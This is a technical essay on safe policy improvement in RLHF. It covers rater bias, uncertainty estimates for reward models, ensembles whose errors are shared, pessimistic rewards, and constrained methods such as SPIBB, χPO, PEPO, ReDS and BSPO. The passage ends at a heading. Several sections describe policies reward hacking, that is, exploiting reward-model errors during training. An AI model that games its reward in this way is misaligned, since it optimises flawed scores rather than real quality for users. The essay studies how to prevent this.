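Safe policy improvement assumes that errors in the reward average out to zero. If raters are consistently wrong by up to *b*, the shortfall can be as large as 2(*e* + *b*), where *e* is the sampling error. More ratings reduce only *e*.

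Suppose that, for the question about combining two uncommon drugs, pharmacists would rate a referral 0.7 and an outright answer 0.5, but an AI judge that prefers confident answers rates the outright answer 0.8. After a million ratings from this judge, switching from referrals to outright answers would be one of the best-supported changes in the dataset, judged by its count. SPIBB would make the switch and lose 0.2 each time by the pharmacists' ratings.

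Datasets labelled by AI have this limitation. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 labelled two earlier datasets, so their quality depended on its judgement. They add that GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on a test of preference judgements and tends to prefer its own responses. Programs that check answers to mathematics and code problems are usually more reliable, but rerunning a set of tests won't find a bug that the tests miss.

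Human ratings depend on who gives them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair of responses. Among the 2,885 pairs on which the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. With only two people in each group, some of that disagreement must be chance. But each of three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This suggests a consistent difference between the groups, though it could also mean that the crowd's labels were less noisy.

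The same labels gave identical rankings of six models by average win rate across rater groups. Jha warns against reading too much into this, since switching groups had a large enough effect that a ranking of ten models would change with probability 0.86. Still, the choice of raters mattered more for single prompts than for averages, so a guarantee about each prompt depends heavily on which raters the developer hires.

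### Tools bring back unknown transitions

A model that searches the web or edits files changes its environment and can't be sure what will happen next. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a system for training such agents, treats each complete model output as one action and notes that the transition probabilities are usually unknown. Errors can then accumulate from step to step, as they did on the grid.

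A developer could try to evaluate a new policy by reweighting old runs by how likely the new policy is to produce them, relative to the old one. A run's weight is the product of the ratios of the new policy's probability to the old policy's at each step. If each ratio can be as high as *C*, the weight can reach *C*ᴴ over *H* steps, and Jiang and Xie show that the data required grows in proportion. For a ratio of 2 and 20 steps, *C*ᴴ is about a million.

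This is another reason to keep most of the baseline's behaviour. If the new policy departs from the baseline at only three of the 20 steps, the factor is at most 8. A developer can therefore test a few large changes with much less data than moderate changes at every step.

SPIBB avoided this exponential growth on the grid because many paths lead through the same square, and it could combine their data. But a transcript only gets longer, so two transcripts that differ at one step never become the same state again. To combine their data, the developer has to decide which differences don't matter.

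### When the state is partly hidden

Agents also have to act on incomplete information. A coding agent receives the output of its commands but not the full state of the machine, and a chatbot can't observe what a user intends. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the agent therefore chooses each action based on all its previous observations and actions.

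Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, extended SPIBB to partially observable problems. Their state consists of the current observation and a limited memory of earlier ones, and they assume that anything further back makes no difference. The theorem keeps its form, except that 2^|S| becomes 2^|Z|, where |Z| is the number of possible observations. For ten observations, four actions, a memory of two observations and the earlier settings for the grid, N is about 24 million, whereas the original formula would give over a billion.

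Their experiments show that SPIBB can do worse than the baseline when the memory is too short. In one, a voicemail system had to save or delete a message without knowing which the user wanted. It could ask, for a penalty of 1, but the answer was unreliable. The reward for a correct choice was 5, while the penalty was 10 for wrongly saving a message and 20 for wrongly deleting one. When the system remembered only the latest observation, SPIBB ended up worse than the baseline even with plenty of data. Raising N from 5 to 50 didn't solve the problem, but letting the system remember one more observation did.

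The baseline's random choices had partly made up for its short memory. Once the counts were high enough, SPIBB replaced those choices with fixed ones. The counts were misleading because each one combined situations that the system couldn't tell apart.

A language model agent can use its whole transcript as the state, so the state leaves out nothing that the transcript records. But then nearly every count is zero or one. A short summary of the transcript gives higher counts, but it may leave out something that matters, as the voicemail system's memory did.

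Simão and colleagues also assume that whoever collected the data chose actions using only the recorded history. This assumption often fails for logs of human work. Suppose customer service staff can see each customer's account and give refunds only to people who deserve them. In the chat logs, refunds would lead to good outcomes, and a model trained on those logs without access to the accounts might give refunds to everyone. Training on more logs of the same kind would make the model more confident in this mistake.

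### What a valid guarantee could be about

A guarantee based on counts needs something that recurs, such as a kind of prompt, because exact texts rarely do. Suppose a developer sorts prompts into 20 categories and compares the new model with the baseline on 1,200 random prompts from each. The developer then uses the new model only in categories where its average rating is at least as high as the baseline's, and uses the baseline everywhere else. With 95% probability, no category's average rating will be more than 0.1 below the baseline's. This takes 48,000 ratings, fewer than HelpSteer3-Preference contains.

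A program can sort the prompts, and its mistakes don't invalidate the guarantee as long as the same program sorts the prompts after deployment. But the guarantee covers only the questions the program labels as medication, which may not include every question a pharmacist would label that way. It also holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. Because the guarantee is relative to the raters' judgments, the developer would probably want pharmacists to rate the medication answers.

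Developers could also group responses. On the drug question, one group might refer the user to a pharmacist and another might answer outright. The new policy could change the probability of each group but leave the baseline to write the response within it. The single-turn bound then applies to groups instead of exact responses, provided the ratings are of responses the baseline wrote. (SPIBB's proof groups moves into long actions for the same reason.)

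Another possibility is to limit a specific harm, such as false medical claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the expected rate of such a harm below a level the user chooses. It relies on the main advantage of language models here, which is that the developer knows exactly how a new policy's action probabilities differ from the old one's, even without knowing how the world will respond.

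That limit is also an average over prompts. A model could meet it and pass the medication test while still giving worse answers about one rare combination of drugs. Testing for this with the same margin would take about 1,200 more prompts about that combination.

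## Should uncertainty lower the reward or tighten the constraint?

When counts are useless, a developer has to estimate how uncertain the reward model's scores are. Training can then either subtract a penalty from the scores of uncertain responses, which is called pessimism, or hold the policy closer to the baseline on uncertain prompts. The two methods lead to very different policies on the question about combining two uncommon drugs.

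### Estimating uncertainty without counts

The most common method is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models from the same set of comparisons, varying the random seed or the sample drawn, and treat the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a smaller version with ten small output layers, or heads, on one shared two-billion-parameter model. The heads gave the same responses different scores even though they were trained identically. The shared version took about nine gigabytes of storage, while ten full reward models would have taken about 90.

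The spread of raw scores across reward models can be a misleading measure of uncertainty, because comparisons determine only the difference between two responses' scores. One reward model could score the answers to the drug question 3 and 4, and another could score them 13 and 14, but both would fit the comparison data equally well because the difference is one point in each case. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, therefore trains the models in its ensembles to keep their scores centred on zero.

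A second method needs only one reward model. Just before it outputs a score, the model summarises the prompt and response as a list of numbers, its last-layer features *h*. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), measure how unusual these features are compared with the training data:

$$u(x,y)=b\,\sqrt{h(x,y)^\top M^{-1}h(x,y)}\qquad\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

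The sum runs over every response in the data, λ is a small positive constant, and *b* sets the scale. If the features record only the kind of request, with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the formula reduces to *b*/√(λ + *n*), where *n* is the number of responses of that kind. With λ = 1, the 1,000 comparisons of cover letters contain 2,000 responses and give an uncertainty of 0.022*b*. The three comparisons on the drug question contain six responses and give 0.38*b*.

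So the formula is a generalised count, and the network's features determine which responses count as similar. If the features don't distinguish two drugs, a question about the unfamiliar one will look familiar. The formula also counts features that a comparison provides no information about. For example, two answers to the same question share the kind of request, so that feature can't affect which answer wins. The Bayesian version in *RewardUQ* avoids this by building *M* from the difference between the two responses' features.

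In a third method, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains one reward model to give each response a distribution of scores, with a mean and a standard deviation. It measures a response's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of other responses. If every standard deviation is 1, the distributions of two responses with the same mean overlap completely, and those of two responses whose means differ by 4 have an overlap of 0.14. A response with an unusually high score therefore looks fairly certain, which is a weakness because over-optimisation produces unusually high scores.

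### Do the estimates find real errors?

Zhang and colleagues tested their measure with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. As reinforcement learning widened the gap between the proxy's scores and the gold scores, the last-layer uncertainty rose. An ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models tracked the gap about as well. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to match the single proxy's compute, tracked it poorly, and on a summarisation task its correlation with the gap was negative.

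These results are encouraging, but a correlation between the uncertainty and the gap doesn't prove that the measure can pick out the bad responses at a given point in training, which a state-by-state rule requires. Both quantities grow during training, as would anything that increases with distance from the baseline, including the KL divergence.

*RewardUQ* compared four methods on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and no method was best throughout. The model's size and starting point mattered most. Methods that rely on fixed features did much better when they started from a model already tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. But these results come from a standard benchmark of responses, and the paper deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, where training pushes the policy toward the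 reward model's mistakes.

Sun and colleagues ran two tests that were more direct. In the first, they moved from ordinary chat to mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. Their model's uncertainty rose, while the uncertainty from two ensemble methods stayed about the same. Recognising Japanese, however, is easier than recognising a plausible but wrong answer about drugs. In the second test, they reversed a share of the training labels. Their model's uncertainty rose as the share approached half and fell beyond it, because most labels then agreed on the reversed preference.

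That second result shows that the model detects disagreement among labels, which is different from a lack of data. If 1,000 comparisons of two cover letters split evenly, a developer has good evidence that people like them equally. A rule that treats that split as uncertainty would impose caution where evidence is plentiful.

### Errors that every judge shares

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree about it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes the main earlier finding, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Every member shared some faults, so the policy could still exploit them. Members differed more usefully when they came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

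The mathematics is simple. Suppose each of *J* reward models makes an error *c* + *u*ⱼ, where *c* is the same for all of them and *u*ⱼ is independent. Then

$$\text{variance of the average's error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}\qquad\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

If four models have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the error of their average has a variance of 0.25 and their disagreement is 0.75. If half of each model's error variance is shared, the variance of the average's error rises to 0.625, while disagreement falls to 0.375. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore be larger for the models with independent errors, even though their average is more accurate.

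Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect the part of the error that all judges share. If every judge overrates outright answers by 0.3, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if outright answers really were 0.3 better. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as pharmacists' ratings. An error that adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt is harmless, because it doesn't change which response scores highest.

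In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge can't be distinguished from an error that the whole panel shares. A better reference is hard to find. On open-ended prompts, the scores of two outside judges from different model families had a correlation of −0.21.

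They also had five judges choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems. The attempts came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time. Averaging all five scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, raised this to 10.8%, which is one more problem. Panels of five did better than single judges by 2.8 percentage points, but the method of combining their scores made no measurable difference.

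### Subtracting a penalty or returning to the baseline

Even if a developer could measure uncertainty perfectly, it would still matter how training used that measure. On the drug question, with β = 0.5, scoring the outright answer (B) 1 point higher than the pharmacist referral (A) raised B's probability from 0.1 to 0.45.

The simplest form of pessimism notices that the question is unfamiliar and subtracts a penalty *k* from the score of every response to it. This changes nothing:

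$$\frac{\pi_b(y)\,e^{(r(y)-k)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_b(y')\,e^{(r(y')-k)/\beta}}=\frac{\pi_b(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_b(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

The factor *e*^(−*k*/β) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. It also cancels in GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. In the last-layer example, both answers to the drug question had an uncertainty of 0.38*b*, so a penalty based on that uncertainty would have no effect on the question where caution matters most.

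Raising β for this prompt does work. The table shows what each treatment does to the probability of answering outright.

| Treatment of the drug question | B's lead over A | β | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Subtract 3 from both scores | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Subtract 2 from B only | −1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Subtract 2 from A and 0.5 from B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
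| Raise β to 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.12 |

At β = 5, B stays near its baseline probability of 0.1, while the cover letter, still at β = 0.5, keeps its improvement. Multiplying β by ten is equivalent to dividing the score gap by ten, so the developer is in effect treating only a tenth of the measured gap as real.

The third and fourth treatments show that pessimism about individual responses can itself move the policy away from the baseline. If only B is uncertain, a large penalty almost eliminates it, although the data don't show that it is bad. SPIBB's stricter variant had the same problem when it banned rarely tried moves on the grid. If A is the more uncertain response, the penalty pushes the policy away from what the baseline usually does. This could easily happen when the comparisons come from other models that rarely refer people to pharmacists.

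Pessimism works better when applied to the difference between the new policy and the baseline, as in Petrik and colleagues' worst-case comparison. Suppose B's true lead on the drug question could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 3. In the worst case, making B more likely lowers quality, and so does making it less likely, so the best choice is to keep the baseline. For the cover letter, the plausible range is 0.86 to 1.14, so making B more likely improves quality even in the worst case. The policy therefore departs from the baseline only where the whole plausible range is on one side of zero, which is the rule we wanted.

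AdvPO, a training method from Zhang and colleagues, is partly of this kind. It looks for the worst plausible reward model, but it judges the policy by its advantage over a set of reference responses. On summarisation, AdvPO's responses won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's and lost 18%. Against a version of PPO that also used the reference responses, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, so much of the original margin came from those responses rather than from the uncertainty. AdvPO also assesses the average change over all prompts, so it doesn't protect each prompt separately.

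Returning to the baseline has its own drawbacks. If outright answers are better, users with drug questions miss the improvement, and if they are dangerous, the model still gives them about as often as before. A constraint in one stage of training may also not protect the model in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models that stayed closer to the baseline during training on fixed data were not safer in later online training, where they exploited a reward model on unfamiliar responses.

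### One formula for pessimistic rewards

Developers who do want to lower uncertain rewards have several rules to choose from. They can average the ensemble's scores, subtract a multiple of the variance, or take the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Treat the reward *r* for a response as a random quantity with distribution *p*, and imagine an adversary who may replace *p* with a worse distribution *Q* but pays for the change in KL divergence:

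$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies each probability by exp(−*r*/β), just as the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the baseline's probabilities by exp(*r*/β). As β grows, the adversary can change less and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the worst possible reward. If *p* is normal, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

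Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest score from any of the models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default, because practical ensembles are too small to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

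The same β sets the strength of both the adversary and the KL penalty on the policy, though the two values could differ. When they are equal, pessimism and the constraint act as substitutes, because a stronger KL penalty shrinks the deduction for uncertainty until it hardly matters. A standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem reverses the sign and raises the reward of uncertain responses, by the variance divided by 2β when the uncertainty is normally distributed. Probability theory therefore doesn't require lowering the reward, and doing so is a decision to guard against a bad case.

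### When pessimism replaced the KL penalty

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pessimism can replace the constraint entirely. Its method, PET, lowers rewards without estimating uncertainty. It repeatedly samples 64 responses to a prompt, takes the one that the reward model scores highest, and trains the reward model to lower that response's score relative to the score of a reference policy's response. The reward model must also keep predicting the annotators' choices, so high scores should fall only where the data don't support them.

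They then trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
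| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training with the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, but training with the pessimistic one didn't. The policy trained with the pessimistic model ended up 114 units from the baseline, so a large divergence isn't harmful in itself. Combining the pessimistic model with a KL penalty did worse than using either alone.

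However, the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The difference was larger in a second test, in which the model had to continue film reviews positively. PET scored 98.3 on average, and the KL penalty scored 91.8. Each test used only one kind of prompt, so neither shows whether a pessimistic reward model would be more cautious about drugs than about cover letters.

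The theory behind PET also doesn't cover this success. It guarantees good results for policies that pick the best of *n* samples. With 64 samples, such a policy is at most 3.2 units from the model it samples from, while the policy trained without a penalty moved 35 times that far.

### What it means for data to cover a policy

The theory of offline reinforcement learning measures how much a dataset reveals about a policy by its coverage. When the baseline π_b wrote the responses in the data, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

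$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 for the baseline and grows as the policy favours responses that the baseline rarely writes. A policy that gives each answer to the drug question half the time has a coefficient of 0.5 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5/0.1, or about 2.8. If the baseline had answered outright only once in a thousand times, the coefficient would be about 250. The KL divergence of the same two policies is 0.51 and 2.76, so it rises about fivefold where the coefficient rises ninetyfold.

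The coefficient limits how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy moves away from the baseline. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the reward model's mean squared error on the baseline's responses is *m*, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most √(*C*^π *m*). With *m* at 0.01, the limit is 0.17 for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. Unlike the similar limit based on KL divergence, this one doesn't require errors to be normally distributed.

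It also explains why the policies in *Catastrophic Goodhart* slip past a KL penalty. The one that produced an enormous error once in a thousand responses had a KL divergence of only about 0.01, but its coverage coefficient is about 101. (The limit itself would still fail in that example, because the errors are so extreme that their mean square is infinite.)

Jiang and Xie distinguish guarantees that need the data to cover all policies from guarantees that need coverage of only one. With an all-policy guarantee, an algorithm is reliable only if the data cover every policy that training could choose, including terrible ones. With a single-policy guarantee, it does about as well as any policy the data cover. The data always cover the baseline, with a coefficient of 1, so a single-policy guarantee implies that the trained policy is never much worse than the baseline, which makes it a form of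 safe policy improvement.

### χ² preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to give this second kind of guarantee. With rewards between 0 and *R*, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(*R*/β) times as likely as the baseline does, which is about 22,000 times for *R* = 5 and β = 0.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method with a built-in KL penalty, and they construct an example in which it either over-optimises or stays far too close to the baseline, whatever the value of β.

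DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty says that a response's reward is β log *z* plus a constant for the prompt, where *z* is the policy's probability for the response divided by the baseline's. The constant cancels when we compare two responses. DPO therefore puts β log *z* in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy until it predicts the annotators' choices:

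$$\max_\pi\ \sum\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_{+})-\beta\,\phi(z_{-})\big)\qquad\text{with }\ \phi(z)=\log z$$

Here *z*₊ is for the preferred response, *z*₋ is for the other one, and σ turns a score gap into a probability. In their method, χPO, Huang and colleagues change φ(*z*) to *z* + log *z* and limit the size of the gap. The extra *z* corresponds to a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is the coverage coefficient apart from a constant shift and scale.

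The change has its largest effect on rare responses. Suppose the baseline produces a response once in a thousand times, the reward model scores it 5 points above the usual one, and β is 0.5. The best policy produces that response 96% of the time under a KL penalty and 0.9% of the time under the new penalty.

For any comparison policy π*, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy satisfies

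$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^{*}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from, *V* limits the reward gaps that these policies imply, and the symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. Only the coverage of π* appears, so a policy that the data cover ninety times worse needs ninety times as many comparisons. This version of the bound requires setting β to suit *C*, which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge, *C* replaces its square root.

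As with SPIBB, the bound is too loose to use as a number. With rewards between 0 and 1, *V* = 2 and an allowed shortfall of 0.1 relative to the baseline, *n* must be about 22,000 times log(|Π|/δ), ignoring the hidden constant. For a neural network, that logarithm grows roughly with the number of parameters. The theorem is useful for identifying what determines how much data is needed. Its guarantee concerns average quality, so it doesn't protect users with drug questions in particular.

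χPO doesn't treat our two prompts differently either. Both have the same baseline probabilities and the same score gap, so in both cases the best policy gives B a probability of 0.20 instead of the 0.45 under a KL penalty. The method assumes that whatever the baseline rarely writes is poorly represented in the data. That is reasonable when the baseline wrote the data, as the theorem requires, but it ignores that annotators compared one kind of prompt 1,000 times and the other three times.

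χPO differed only modestly from DPO in experiments by other researchers. In Xu and colleagues' tests, χPO won 39.2% of the summarisation comparisons and DPO won 38.8%. On film reviews, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO scored 95.0.

### When the baseline did not write the data

Developers often train on responses that other models wrote. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities nobody outside OpenAI can compute. The ratio in χPO then compares the policy with a model that didn't write those responses, so the guarantee no longer applies.

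*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between policies instead. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into *L* equal parts and trains a policy on each part with a cautious version of DPO. To answer a prompt, it gives each response the lowest probability any of these policies assigns to it, apart from a per-prompt adjustment, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

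Suppose three policies answer the drug question outright with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The lowest probabilities across the three are 0.1 for answering outright and 0.5 for the referral, so, ignoring the adjustment, PEPO answers outright 17% of the time. If all three policies chose the warmer cover letter 45% of the time, PEPO would too. Unlike χPO, PEPO can therefore be more cautious on one prompt than on another with the same baseline probabilities. But it is still pessimistic and doesn't simply return to the baseline. If the first policy had given the outright answer a probability of 0.02, PEPO would answer outright about 4% of the time, well below the baseline's 10%.

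PEPO did better than the other methods when the data came from a mixture of models. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of its starting model, using the best point in each training run. The last method adds an imitation loss to DPO, and Huang and colleagues proved that its guarantee can fail for sets of policies like those of a language model.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation |
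|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while PEPO levelled off. PEPO needed only two or three policies to do this. Adding more made the smaller models worse because each policy then learned from fewer comparisons. Splitting the data also can't expose a bias that is present in all of it.

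PEPO's theorem gives a single-policy guarantee even when the source of the data is unknown, but only for a finite list of prompts and responses. For 10,000 prompts with four responses each and δ = 0.05, it requires 53 policies instead of two or three. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an allowed shortfall of 0.1, it also requires more than 40 million comparisons, before counting the factors that the bound omits. The theorem applies to whole responses, whereas the tested version combines probabilities one token at a time. Barla and colleagues think the most important open problem is extending the guarantee to general policies when the source of the data is unknown.

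## Do constraints that vary by state or token work better in practice?

In several experiments, constraints that vary by state or by token have beaten uniform ones, both on robots and on language models. But the strength of the constraint mostly depended on how varied the data were, how much a word seemed to matter, or where it came in a response. None of these factors reflects how much evidence supports a change, so the results support the proposal only indirectly.

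### Data that vary in some states and not in others

Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some dangerous. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call such data heteroskedastic because the variety of behaviour differs sharply between states. A policy trained on these drivers should copy them at the red light but imitate only the best of them on the motorway.

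The researchers built a maze to show why a uniform constraint works poorly here. The moves in the data always led towards the goal in the maze's narrow hallways, but mostly led away from it in the wide rooms. Two standard offline methods failed to reach the goal at any constraint strength the researchers tried. Strong constraints made the policy copy the aimless moves in the rooms, and weak ones let it hit the walls in the hallways.

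One of those methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the estimated value of each action by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where μ is the behaviour policy that produced the data and α is the same in every state. Suppose the right move makes up 5% of the data in a room. A policy that always took it would see its value fall by 19α. In a hallway, where the data already go the right way, following them costs nothing. An α large enough to stop bad experiments in the hallway therefore makes the right move in the room look terrible.

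Singh and colleagues measure this problem by how unevenly a policy's divergence from the data, *D*, is spread over states:

$$C_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2\sim\pi}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{d(s_1)}}-\sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{d(s_2)}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here *d*(*s*) is the share of the data that comes from state *s*. In a maze with one hallway state and one room state, equally common in the data and visited equally often, the measure is zero if the policy diverges by 1 in each. If it diverges by 0 in the hallway and 2 in the room, the average divergence is still 1, but the measure is 2.

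They then prove, in the framework of safe policy improvement, that for any shortfall ζ a developer will accept, a larger *C*_diff requires a larger α, which lowers the most that the policy can improve on the data. This holds even if the developer picks the best possible α. The theorem applies the safety requirement to an upper bound on the shortfall, so it limits what a developer could certify, which may be less than what a typical training run would achieve.

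Their method, ReDS, modifies CQL. CQL raises the value of whatever actions the data contain, including a wrong move that makes up most of the data in a room. ReDS trains a second policy to find actions that are common in the data but have low estimated values, and it also lowers the values of those actions, which cancels much of the increase. The result approximates a support constraint, which lets the policy choose any action that appears in the data but no others. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts at the maze.

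The table compares the two methods on harder tasks. In the first four, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, and in the rest, a robot arm works from camera images. The second column gives the standard deviation of the divergence across states, which the researchers used as a practical substitute for *C*_diff.

| Task | Variation across states | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy data | 18 | 55 | 73 |
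| Medium maze, biased data | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy data | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased data | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Pick up and place an object | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Sort objects into bins, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Sort objects into bins, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS helped most where the variation was greatest and made little difference elsewhere, apart from one maze where it did worse. This pattern is better evidence than the size of any single gain, because each maze result comes from only three runs. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its true performance, which a developer couldn't do without a simulator. On the standard maze datasets, the variation was only about 2, which may be why earlier studies found little use for support constraints.

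A support constraint is also not enough by itself. Two earlier support-constrained methods scored zero on all four mazes. Support is a much weaker condition than good evidence. An action that appears only once in the data has support, but SPIBB would still copy the baseline's probability for it. ReDS relaxes the constraint where the data are varied and some actions look better than others, but with few observations an action can look better by luck.

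### Keeping a language model inside the reward model's data

Dai and colleagues applied a support constraint to language models in a method called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). Their reward model outputs both the usual score and a prediction of the next token, which it learns to make by imitating the responses in its preference data. This prediction serves as the behaviour policy μ, and a token *a* has support in state *s* when μ(*a* | *s*) is positive.

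During reinforcement learning, BSPO estimates the value of each token by the rule

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if }\mu(a\mid s)>0\\[4pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *s*′ is the text with the new token added and *Q*_min is the lowest total reward that any response could earn. The first line is the standard rule: a token's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. The second line makes every unsupported token look as bad as possible, whatever score the reward model would give the finished response.

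The proofs of the theorems start from the fact that each application of the rule shrinks any error in the values by the factor γ, so the values settle on a single solution. In that solution, unsupported tokens have the minimum value and the values of supported tokens are never overstated, so an update that picks the highest-valued tokens will pick supported ones. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, the second line no longer affects it, and its values equal the ordinary ones. Each further update then improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. Dai and colleagues contrast this with penalties based on KL divergence or ensembles, which also change the rewards of familiar responses.

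However, the reward in these theorems is the reward model's score, not true quality. If the reward model overrates some supported response, the theorem guarantees that training will move towards it. The theorem also doesn't compare the result with the baseline. The proof of steady improvement begins once the policy uses only supported tokens, so if the baseline often writes unsupported ones, the first update could lower even the reward model's score.

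Even in the best run, the reward model picked the wrong response in about a quarter of the supported pairs. The accuracies given earlier, 75.91% on supported responses and 58.10% on unsupported ones, came from the run with the widest gap. The other two runs had gaps of about 9 and 16 points.

### What "zero probability" means in practice

A neural network that predicts the next token gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a test for zero probability would never reject anything. Dai and colleagues instead treat a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is at most 10⁻⁴, and assign it a value of −15. Thresholds of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ also worked well. The model improved more slowly during training at 10⁻³, perhaps because the rule rejected some familiar tokens, and at 10⁻⁷, perhaps because it accepted some unfamiliar ones.

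The threshold therefore applies to a predicted probability rather than a count from the data. Because the predictor generalises, it can give a word a probability of 1% in a context that never occurred in the data. The test also checks one token at a time, so BSPO would probably accept either "40 milligrams" or "400 milligrams" in a sentence about a dose, since both consist of ordinary digits.

The question about combining two uncommon drugs has a similar problem. "Yes" and "No" are both normal ways to begin an answer, so BSPO would leave the choice between them to the reward model, whose training data included only three relevant comparisons. Dai and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response. Every option then has the same minimum value, so the values don't favor returning to the baseline.

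### How well BSPO worked

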